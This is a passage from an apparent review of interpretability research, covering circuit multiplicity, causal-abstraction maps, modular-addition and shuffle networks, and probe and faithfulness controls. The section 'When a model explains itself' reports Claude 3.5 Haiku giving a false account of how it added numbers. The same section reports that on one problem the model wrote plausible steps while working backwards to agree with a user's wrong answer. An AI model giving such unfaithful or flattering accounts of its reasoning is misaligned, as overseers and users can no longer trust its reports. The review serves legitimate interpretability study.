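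Their main example is a network trained to compute XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. For each possible circuit, they deleted the rest of the network and checked whether the circuit still computed XOR without error. They found 85 circuits that did. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that was consistent with its activations. On average, a circuit had about 536 complete sets of labels, which makes 45,543 explanations in all.

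Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate values under interchange interventions. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Interchange interventions can distinguish two algorithms when we know which components to swap, but this search allowed different neurons for each algorithm.

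The figure of 45,543 exaggerates the problem somewhat. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 sets of labels for one circuit in a similar network. In several of them, the first-layer neurons compute "not both" and "neither", and a neuron in the next layer either combines the two with "or" or simply passes on "not both". The two versions disagree only when "not both" is 0 and "neither" is 1. No input produces that combination, because the input values would have to be both 1 and both 0, but an intervention can produce it by copying "not both" from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0). Other labels multiply because a neuron has three distinct levels of activation, and the method allows more than one way to divide them between 0 and 1. Stricter tests would remove some of these explanations. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss, because they had already passed tests that used interventions.

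The number of explanations also grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. But a larger network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

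Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The task was to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another. If the text introduces Juana and Kristi and continues "Kristi gave it to", the right name is Juana. Chen and colleagues searched for a circuit that does this with every other connection switched off, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both pick the right name every time. They share only 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of the 2,351 distinct connections in the two circuits.

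Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit found this way is one valid realisation among many, and that the network normally supports the task in several ways at once. Their own figures cast some doubt on the second conclusion. When they removed only the first circuit, the network chose the right name 46.2 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, even though it still contained more than 90 per cent of the second circuit. The second circuit evidently works in isolation, but this does not mean it can perform the task while the rest of the network is active. Selecting a thousand connections out of more than thirty thousand builds a new, small network from parts of the old one, and the new network may perform the task differently.

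### When the map does the work

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the alignment map can be as complicated as one likes, then under fairly mild conditions any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The conditions are that the possible inputs can be listed, the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables, different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and, for each output, every layer has some set of activations that leads to it.

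The last two conditions explain why the result holds. If every input produces different activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input from them. And if every output can be produced by some set of activations, the map can replace the current activations with ones that produce the algorithm's output. The map then does the computing, so the match reveals very little about the network. Hilary Putnam and John Searle used similar reasoning decades earlier against loose definitions of computation. They argued that if any mapping from physical states to program states is acceptable, ordinary objects run almost every program.

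Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such a map could be found in practice, since the proof shows only that one exists. They repeated the experiment with the two pairs of objects, using a three-layer network with 16 neurons in each hidden layer. With rotations, the match to the expected algorithm was much worse in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network does its computation. That difference disappeared when they used flexible maps, which gave a nearly perfect match in every layer. They could also fit the algorithm to an untrained network with random weights, with an interchange accuracy of over 80 per cent.

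Sutter and colleagues found starker results in language models. They used the task with the two names and models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million weights. The algorithm picks the answer based on the order in which the names occur. Flexible maps reached an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent on models of every size before any training. For the largest model, a map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage of training, though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. A flexible map gives a researcher far more freedom to fit than Nicholson had with his invented elements.

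### Restricting the map

One remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. Many researchers already do this because they think networks store concepts as directions in activation space. There is a good deal of evidence for that, including the Pythia experiment, in which rotations matched the algorithm well only once the model had learned the task. But some small networks store information in ways that no rotation can separate. Sutter and colleagues therefore see a dilemma, since simple maps may miss real mechanisms and complicated ones may find mechanisms that are not there. They say they have no principled way to choose the right level of complexity.

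Even simple maps can mislead. *Parasite Features* returns to the language model with the useless neuron for gender. Suppose the model's activations also have a direction for grammatical number, where −1 leads to a singular verb and +1 to a plural one, and the neuron is −3 for a masculine subject and +3 for a feminine one. A sentence about one man then has the values (−1, −3), and a sentence about one woman has (−1, 3). If we treat the sum of the two values as a single feature, it is −4 for the man and 2 for the woman. To copy the woman's sum into the man's sentence without changing the difference between his two values, we have to add 3 to each. This gives (2, 0), so the model writes a plural verb.

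The usual method allows this swap because taking sums and differences amounts to a rotation. The swap seems to show that feminine subjects cause plural verbs, but the model never uses the neuron. The swap works by reading a difference along one direction and writing it onto another.

Nobody would believe that particular explanation, because it fails to predict that the model writes "is" after "the woman", like any other competent model. An explanation that also predicts the outputs is more likely to mislead. For sums of two-digit numbers, researchers had proposed that Llama 3.1 8B records whether to carry a 1, as children learn to do. Rotations alone could not reveal this record. When the 2026 team also allowed two of the rotated axes to be stretched, it found a feature that behaved as a carry should. For example, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from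 91 to 81.

Then they deleted the two-dimensional space containing this feature. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 per cent to 98.8 per cent, so it hardly needed that space to add. This is strong evidence but not quite proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The geometry supports the same conclusion. In subject-verb agreement, which is a genuine case, unaltered sentences already lie in the region that produces their own output. For the carry, however, the direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one is at right angles to the direction that changes the answer by ten.

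### Preferring the simplest explanation

Another reply is to choose the simplest explanation that passes. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough. In their networks, choosing by simplicity still left more than one explanation, and they ask whether a completely different explanation should be rejected just because it involves one more neuron.

Experiments can give a more definite answer when the claim is narrower. A study by He and colleagues used the task with the two names to test GPT-2 and five networks of the same design that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training. It looked for the attention heads, the components that move information between words, that carry the answer at the last word. In each of the five networks, exactly one pair of the 144 heads is enough to control the answer more than 90 per cent of the time, and no single head is enough. GPT-2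 needs three heads. Chen and colleagues found many circuits for nearly the same task, but they had switched off the rest of the network, while He and colleagues left it running.

Showing that a set of heads is the smallest that is enough takes many interventions. In seven larger models, He and colleagues tested 223 claims that a set of heads no larger than a given size is enough, and confirmed 220 of them with between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. Ruling out every pair of heads took between 100,000 and 300,000. Using both kinds of evidence, they could determine the exact number of heads needed in six of 16 combinations of model and task. Even these results only locate the answer in the network, without explaining how the network arrived at it.

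### Accepting several explanations

One can also give up the idea that there must be a single right explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. An engineer who wants to control a network may be content with any explanation that lets them do so.

This seems reasonable when the explanations have all the same testable consequences, but many rival explanations of a network don't. Two that assign the same step to different neurons will usually lead to different predictions about the effect of changing those neurons, and two that fit the same sentences may lead to different predictions about new ones. When the predictions differ, the explanations are competitors, like the XOR programs, and one should look for a test that separates them.

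Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map makes the two match, even a very strange map. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation, because people want explanations to cover new cases too. For example, one possible explanation of how a child compares pairs of shapes and faces is that the child checks whether the items in each pair match, then compares the results. If so, the child should also succeed with pairs of arrows, and failure would count against the explanation. They also cite Jing Huang and colleagues, who found that using simple maps to locate an algorithm's variables in a language model helps predict how well the model will do on variants of a task. One such task is to judge whether a price lies between two bounds, and a variant might give the price in Turkish lira.

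The flexible maps do badly by this standard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its interchange accuracy was low, even though the algorithm it was supposed to have found works for any two names.

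## Where the mechanism has been traced, how did explanations that fitted behaviour fare?

The best-studied cases are small networks that researchers trained to do arithmetic. Researchers can run such a network on every possible input, and they fully understand the mathematics of the task, but they still disagree about how some of these networks work.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that does modular addition. It adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 comes to 7. Clocks do the same with 12, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but failed on the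 others, presumably because it had memorised the training sums. It got the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed success that researchers call grokking.

By then the explanation "it adds the numbers and takes the remainder" predicted almost every output, but it did not show how the network computed them. Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. If each step from one number to the next turns through 14/113 of a full circle, or 44.6 degrees, then 100 lies at 140.2 degrees and 20 at 172.0 degrees, ignoring full turns. These angles add up to 312.2 degrees, which is where 7 lies. The network needs no separate step for the remainder, because 113 steps lead back to the start.

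The network works with the cosines and sines of these angles. It combines them according to a formula from school trigonometry, in which a and b are the two numbers and w is the angle of one step:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A similar formula gives the sine. The network then gives each possible answer c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c))

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. But on the circle described above, 15 lies only 3.2 degrees from 7, so it scores 0.998 and the network could easily confuse the two. The network therefore uses five circles, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts in 113, and adds up the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

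Scores built from the five circles accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's actual scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the network performed clearly worse, but removing everything except the five cut its loss, the measure of error used in training, by 70 per cent. The explanation also made sense of grokking. The circles began to form after about 1,400 passes through the data, when the network was still failing on new sums. The sudden improvement came later, as training removed the memorised answers.

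### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues named this procedure the Clock and asked whether similar networks also use it. They trained networks to add modulo 59. Some were ordinary transformers, and others had attention heads fixed to pass on both numbers equally. The trigonometric formula requires multiplication, which ordinary attention can help with. With fixed attention, a network can only average the two points before passing the result on.

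Averaging turns out to be nearly enough. The midpoint between two points on a circle lies in the direction halfway between them, or in exactly the opposite direction. Doubling the angle of the midpoint gives the sum of the two original angles in both cases, since twice 180 degrees is a full turn. But the midpoint lies closer to the centre the further apart the two points are, and this weakens the score:

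score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues called this procedure the Pizza, because the midpoint falls inside the circle and the network has to find which slice it is in. The first factor is the same for every c, so the right answer still gets the highest score. The procedure fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles makes up for this, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

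The two kinds of network differed on several measures:

| Measure | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| How similarly the scores respond to small changes in each of the two inputs | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| How little the right answer's score depends on the gap between a and b (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy when the network keeps only its three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. A researcher who had only the Clock formula might well have considered 75 per cent a rough success and blamed the rest on noise.

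Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary transformers use the Clock either. For *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of networks and downloaded those that Zhong and colleagues had published. They examined the values entering each neuron's ReLU, the operation that sets negative values to zero. In the supposed Clock network, these values formed the same filled disc as in the Pizza network, and two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of their variation. The Clock would have produced a plain circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

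On this account, a typical neuron adds a wave that depends on a to another that depends on b. The products that the trigonometric formula needs arise afterwards, when ReLU cuts off the negative part of the sum. This doesn't make the two designs identical. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call them "nearly" the same, and the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured still need explaining.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already proposed a more general description that covers both. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. The primes 59 and 113 have no smaller factors to divide by, but each wave in the network still picks out a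 group of candidates near its peaks, and a few waves together leave only one. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of waves required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For 113, their formula implies that six randomly chosen frequencies give at least a 90 per cent chance that every wrong answer scores more than 10 per cent below the right one, which is close to the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues had found.

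The general description covers many networks partly because it leaves many details unspecified. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. They trained networks of up to four layers and found that the description held across designs, though in transformers the neurons beyond the first layer needed more complicated waves. They also found that letting a network learn how to represent its inputs greatly reduces the number of frequencies it uses, and they say they don't know why.

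The 2023 explanation has therefore held up fairly well. The circles, the handful of frequencies and the summed cosines still appear in later accounts, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) treats the interventions as strong evidence that the network depends on them. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a quite different kind of network, one that generates images. The account of how the network adds the angles has changed, however, so the original explanation was true at a coarser level than Nanda and colleagues claimed.

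Some newer results revise smaller details. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks as taking a majority vote among neurons, each of which settles on a single frequency during training. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), the waves in a network's input weights are nearly square, jumping between two values, instead of smooth. In the same study, researchers trained networks on data with so many wrong labels that the networks got only 0.40 per cent of sums right. They then read the timing of the waves off the weights and used it to build an idealised network, which scored 95.8 per cent. The structure was evidently in the weights, but the idealised network's high score does not make it a good explanation of why the trained networks got nearly every sum wrong.

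### Two explanations of the same shuffles

Shuffling is a harder version of the same problem. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing one after another always gives the same result as a single rearrangement from the 120. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine like this a group. Modular addition is another example, but with shuffles the order matters.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as two others done in sequence. They proposed that the network turns each of the two shuffles into a matrix (a square table of numbers), multiplies the matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for every possible answer. For modular addition, the matrices describe turns of a circle, and the procedure becomes the Clock.

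The evidence looked much like the evidence for the Clock. These shuffles have a short list of basic sets of matrices, called irreducible representations, and two of them explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When Chughtai and colleagues kept only this part of the scores, the loss fell by 70 per cent.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number. In their account, each neuron checks something much simpler, such as whether the two shuffles together move the card in place 1 to place 5.

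The first shuffle sends that card to some place in between, and the neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for places 1 to 5 respectively. The second shuffle brings a card to place 5 from one of the five places, and the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for places 1 to 5. The two numbers cancel only if the first shuffle leaves the card where the second picks it up, so a sum of zero means that the card ends in place 5. With 25 such checks, one for each pair of places, the network can identify any shuffle. The shuffles that give a neuron the same number form what mathematicians call a coset.

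In the 128 networks that Stander and colleagues trained on five cards and 100 more on six, over 99 per cent of the neurons showed signs of this grouping. They then altered the five-card networks in ways for which their account made definite predictions:

| Change to the network | Mean accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Exchange the stored values for the first and second shuffles | 1% | 4.76 |
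| Reverse the sign of both numbers each neuron receives | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reverse the sign of only one of them | 0% | about 22.4 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |

The last result, from replacing ReLU with the absolute value, is the most striking. A ReLU neuron outputs zero whether its sum is negative or zero, though only a zero sum means that the card is in the right place. The absolute value is zero only when the sum is zero, so the network should improve if the coset account is right. Its loss fell by a factor of several million. Stander and colleagues point out that the matrix account does not predict this. They also argue that most of the evidence for the matrix account fits the coset account equally well.

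They wrote that they had completely reverse engineered the network. A year later, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found both accounts incomplete. In the coset account, a neuron's two numbers cancel when the card arrives in the right place, but the account doesn't specify how far from zero their sum must be otherwise. If it were often close to zero, the network would make mistakes. The matrix account doesn't explain how a network could multiply matrices using only ReLU. Wu and colleagues also ran the same interventions on a network where they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. The earlier good results therefore gave the coset account much less support than they had seemed to, although a bad result would have counted heavily against it.

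Their own explanation joins the two earlier ones. With four cards, each card can be pictured as a corner of a tetrahedron, and every shuffle turns or reflects the tetrahedron onto itself. A matrix describes this movement, as Chughtai and colleagues had thought. But a neuron's value depends only on which corner moves to a particular position, so it is the same for whole groups of shuffles, as Stander and colleagues had observed. Five cards need the equivalent figure in four dimensions. The explanation also accounts for a result left unexplained in 2023, that networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. A complete circuit uses a neuron for every pair of corners. The more common representation needs a figure with five corners, and therefore 25 neurons, while the other needs ten corners and 100 neurons.

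Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and used each explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for each network. With the coset account, this minimum was zero for every network. With their own explanation, it was at least 95 per cent for 45 networks and zero for about half. They found that many of the networks where their explanation failed departed from it in identifiable ways, such as leaving out some pairs of corners. Yet all 100 networks, including those that nobody yet understands, had the properties that the two earlier papers had correctly described.

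Part of the matrix account has since gained theoretical support. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any finite group, training an idealised two-layer network almost surely drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation. This network squares its inputs, whereas the earlier ones used ReLU, and it is trained on every possible pair, so the proof doesn't settle how the earlier networks combine their neurons.

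### How language models add

No one designed large language models to add, and addition is a tiny part of what they do. Researchers have given at least three accounts of how they add.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku's circuit for 36 + 59, the path that finds the last digit resembles a memorised multiplication table. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that activates when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and favours answers ending in 5. The other path's estimate of the total can be quite rough, because the candidates ending in 5 are ten apart. Any estimate between 90 and 100 is good enough to select 95.

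*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) gives a similar account, describing the network's method in its subtitle as a "bag of heuristics". The paper classifies individual neurons by the simple rules they seem to follow. One neuron favours outputs such as 5, 05 and 005, and the paper classifies it partly as a rule for results between 4 and 6. No single rule of this kind can add, but a network can get the right answer by combining enough of them.

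*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes a more orderly mechanism, in which language models represent numbers on a helix, a circle drawn out along a line, and add them with the Clock. In one model, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The helix has only nine adjustable parameters, yet at some layers it fits the activations better than a general-purpose statistical summary with 27 dimensions. Activation patching suggests that the model also uses the helix.

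The inference that the models use the Clock is weaker. The paper treats computing the helix for the sum as the crux of the Clock, and so takes finding it in three models as compelling evidence that all three use the procedure. But the helix shows what a model computes at that point, not how. A Pizza network also ends up with the cosine and sine of the sum, though it gets them by averaging, and a collection of separate rules might conceivably produce them too.

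The three accounts may conflict less than they seem to. On a circle with ten steps, 36 and 59 lie at 6 and 9, and their sum lies at 5. Their positions along the line give a rough idea of size. The circle and the line resemble the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a neuron that follows a rule for results in a certain range could be contributing to the estimate of size. If so, the trigonometric account may be a fair summary of what many small rules achieve together. The disagreement would then be about whether the model has a single procedure for adding, which matters for predicting how it will handle unusual numbers.

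Some explanations of language models have held up under intervention without this much revision, such as the two-step account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin. Another explains how the model correctly gives the opposite of "small" in several languages. It might have learned each language separately, or it might use the same concepts of smallness and opposites in all of them. Anthropic reports that the same core features are active whichever language the question is in, and that the model then puts the answer into that language. The proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

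*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news report on the research, describes a test in which researchers replaced the model's features for opposites with features for synonyms, and the model answered "little" instead of "large". Similar swaps worked in the other languages, as expected if the languages share features. But the synonym features had to be about four times as active as normal, which put the network in a state it would not reach by itself. The languages probably do share features, but the explanation may leave out other parts of the network that normally help produce the answer.

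### When a model explains itself

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 was false as an account of the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues traced, whereas the explanations of modular addition and shuffling only needed correcting in places. Anthropic suggests this happened because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people have written, but had to learn to do sums without such a guide.

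Mistakes would not necessarily expose the false explanation. Someone who forgets to carry when using the school method gets 85, as does a network that combines a last digit of 5 with an estimate slightly below 90. An answer of 105 would be more useful evidence, since it could come from an estimate that was too high but not from a forgotten carry.

In this example the model explained itself after it had answered. Many models now write out their reasoning first and can use it to reach the answer, but this reasoning may not match the mechanism either. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku problems in which it had to multiply a number by 5 and round down. When the number was the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that the root is 0.8, and the circuit showed it working out the root. When the number was the cosine of 23423, which the model has no good way to calculate, it wrote down a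 value anyway, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation behind it.

In a third version, the user said they had worked out the cosine problem by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and agreed with the user. In the circuit, the model had worked backwards from the user's answer to find a number that would give 4 when multiplied by 5. The written steps looked much the same as in the honest case, and each followed from the one before, but they left out the role of the user's answer in producing the 0.8.

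So a model's stated reasoning can be accurate, empty or misleading on problems that look almost identical. The examples are single prompts that the researchers chose as illustrations, so they don't show how common each kind is. They do make it hard to defend a general rule that written reasoning always reveals the mechanism or never does. Misleading reasoning is the worst kind for a safety researcher, because it looks like independent support for a conclusion that the user supplied.

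### Planets without gravity

An explanation in terms of a scientific law can seem especially convincing, such as the claim that a network has discovered gravity because it predicts the paths of planets accurately. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested this idea without tracing any circuits. They reasoned that the way a network generalises from a small amount of data on a new task shows what it assumes about the world.

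Their network predicted trajectories very well. They then adapted it to predict the force on a planet, which according to Newton is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that had been using this law to predict orbits should have needed little further training to predict the forces. But the network showed no tendency towards Newton's law. When the researchers used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predicted forces, they got a law that made no physical sense.

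It is possible to predict orbits accurately without Newton's law of gravity. A planet moves smoothly, so continuing the curve through its last few positions predicts its next one fairly well over a short interval. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses in the early seventeenth century, decades before Newton explained them by a force. Many procedures would fit the trajectories, and only some of them involve anything like gravity.

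The result is good evidence against the claim that the network had learned Newtonian mechanics in general, but weaker evidence about the particular calculations inside it. Adapting a network changes it, and a network might use something equivalent to Newton's law in a form that a small amount of further training cannot turn into forces. The nonsensical force law also doesn't show how the network predicted the orbits.

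The general grasp may matter most to someone who wants to use the network on a new problem. Vafa and colleagues found that models that did better on their test also did better when adapted to other tasks that depend on the same underlying laws. The difference would matter to an engineer who hoped to reuse the network to calculate the forces on a spacecraft, though not to one who only wanted next week's planetary positions.

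## Which tests expose an explanation that only fits?

One way to catch an explanation that fits for the wrong reasons is to give the network a new task, as Vafa and colleagues did. Researchers devised most of the other tests after such an explanation had misled someone.

### Trying the method where there is nothing to find

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the scans found places in its brain whose activity seemed to vary with the emotions in the pictures. The mistake was to test many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 50 false alarms.

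Interpretability researchers can make a similar check by applying a method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the method still produces an explanation, its explanation of a trained network is weaker evidence than it looks. An early example from 2018 involved saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its decision. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that these maps can still look plausible after researchers randomise the network's weights. For instance, a map that mostly follows the outlines of objects would look sensible whatever the network had learned.

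Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. To score the features an autoencoder finds, researchers usually have a language model describe each feature from texts that activate it. A language model then uses the description to judge whether the right words are marked in other texts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of the models with random weights. For the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the random copies overlapped. When the researchers fed the trained network random noise in place of words, the scores fell almost to chance, so the method does not give high scores to everything.

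A random network can do well because it still turns the same word into similar numbers each time. In the random copies, the autoencoders found features for single words such as "trainers" and "papers", which are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different words. This spread increased from layer to layer in the trained network but not in the random copies. They therefore conclude that a high average score is poor evidence that autoencoders find something real in trained networks, not that they find nothing real. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for autoencoders, supports this reading. When it compared a trained Pythia model with a billion weights to a random one, autoencoders did better on the trained network by most measures, but only slightly better on the score for descriptions, and worse on one measure.

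A random network can also replace guessing as the standard that a probe has to beat. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test of whether BERT, an older language model, represents the difference between favourable and unfavourable film reviews. The researchers trained probes on each layer of BERT and on 100 copies with random weights, then calculated

p = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) / 101

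If the trained network beats all 100 random copies, p is 1/101, or just under 0.01. Probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. Probes on the copies can do well because a word like "awful" indicates a reviewer's opinion, and enough information about the word survives the random layers for a probe to find. BERT may still have learned something about reviews.

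The choice of control matters too. In another experiment, the researchers trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model's activations. This time the control had randomised layers but kept the model's trained embeddings, the numbers that represent each word fragment at the input. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and probes after the random layers explained about 38 per cent. Probes on the last layers of the trained model did significantly better than those on the random layers. The trained layers therefore do add some information about location, but if the researchers had compared the probes only with guessing, they would have attributed to those layers much that was already in the embeddings.

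### Interventions that create their own effect

An intervention can change a network's output as predicted even when it acts on a part that normally does nothing, as with the gender neuron in *Parasite Features*. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units take the values x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals x. The first unit isn't connected to the output and the second is always zero, so the output normally comes entirely from the third.

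Suppose we run the network on 1 and copy in a value from a run on 5. We treat the sum of the first two units as a single feature and copy only that, leaving the difference between the units unchanged. The sum becomes 5 and the difference stays at 1, so the units become 3 and 2. The output is now 2 × 2 + 1, or 5, as it would be if we had changed the input to 5. The swap therefore seems to show that these two units represent the input, even though the network never uses them.

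Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2, on the task of choosing between two names, which researchers call indirect object identification. An earlier study by Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced a circuit for this task, in which some attention heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second. Makelov and colleagues used a program to search for a single direction that carries this information. They searched in one layer's neurons, which the earlier study had found to contribute little, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then copied activations between sentences with the names in opposite orders:

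| What they copied | Loss of preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the layer's neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect later layers | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the neurons in the layer | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A loss of 100 per cent would mean that the network no longer preferred either name on average. The direction in the layer's neurons seems to have a large effect, but copying the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. A direction that the network really used should have kept most of its effect after the part that cannot affect later layers was removed. The layer's 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions cannot affect later layers.

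Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information. They point out that a plainly genuine direction can fail the test. In the three-unit network, the third unit carries the input, but part of its direction has no effect on the output, because the effects of raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 cancel out. When they removed this part and copied from a run on 5 into a run on 1, the output rose only to 1.8.

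That figure depends on the direction's length. The removal shortens the direction, and Wu and colleagues used it at its reduced length. Stretching it back to full length, as the usual definition of the swap requires, makes the output 5, and the third unit passes. But the misleading direction then passes too, with the same output. The three-unit network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works, and Makelov and colleagues had themselves called its division into used and unused directions artificial.

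The two groups disagree mainly about what counts as a result on GPT-2. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got similar figures. Intervening on the layer's neurons changed about 4 per cent of answers, and intervening on the residual stream changed about 70 per cent. Wu and colleagues regard 4 per cent as a failure to find anything, so they think nobody should have been misled. They also show that a network can lose half its preference for the right name with hardly any change in behaviour, as when the name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several parts of a network often contribute to one answer, and that three parts with an effect of this size would change it.

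Both points seem right, since the loss of preference can mislead on its own, and so can a count of changed answers when several parts contribute to the answer. The easiest precaution is to copy the whole component as well, and to be suspicious if a small piece has a much larger effect than the whole.

### Scores that depend on how one removes the rest

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87 per cent of GPT-2's preference for the right name when they disabled the rest of the network. Disabling can mean replacing an activation with its average over many sentences or with its value on one other sentence. It can apply to whole components or only to the connections between them, and at every word or only at the words where the circuit doesn't use that component.

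Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested these variations on the same circuit. Replacing connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially. The version closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, with connections replaced at specific words, gave a median score well over 100 per cent, meaning the right name's lead over the wrong one was larger in the circuit than in the whole network. Scores were lower when the replacement values came from another sentence instead of averages, and when replacements were made at every word instead of specific ones.

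The circuit's score even depended on whether we average over sentences before or after dividing the circuit's preference by the network's. Suppose the network's preference for the right name is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. If we average first, both preferences are 2.5 and the circuit scores 100 per cent. If we divide first, the circuit scores 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5. The circuit matched the network on average but not on many individual sentences. Miller and colleagues found a few sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the network's preference, the divisor, was close to zero.

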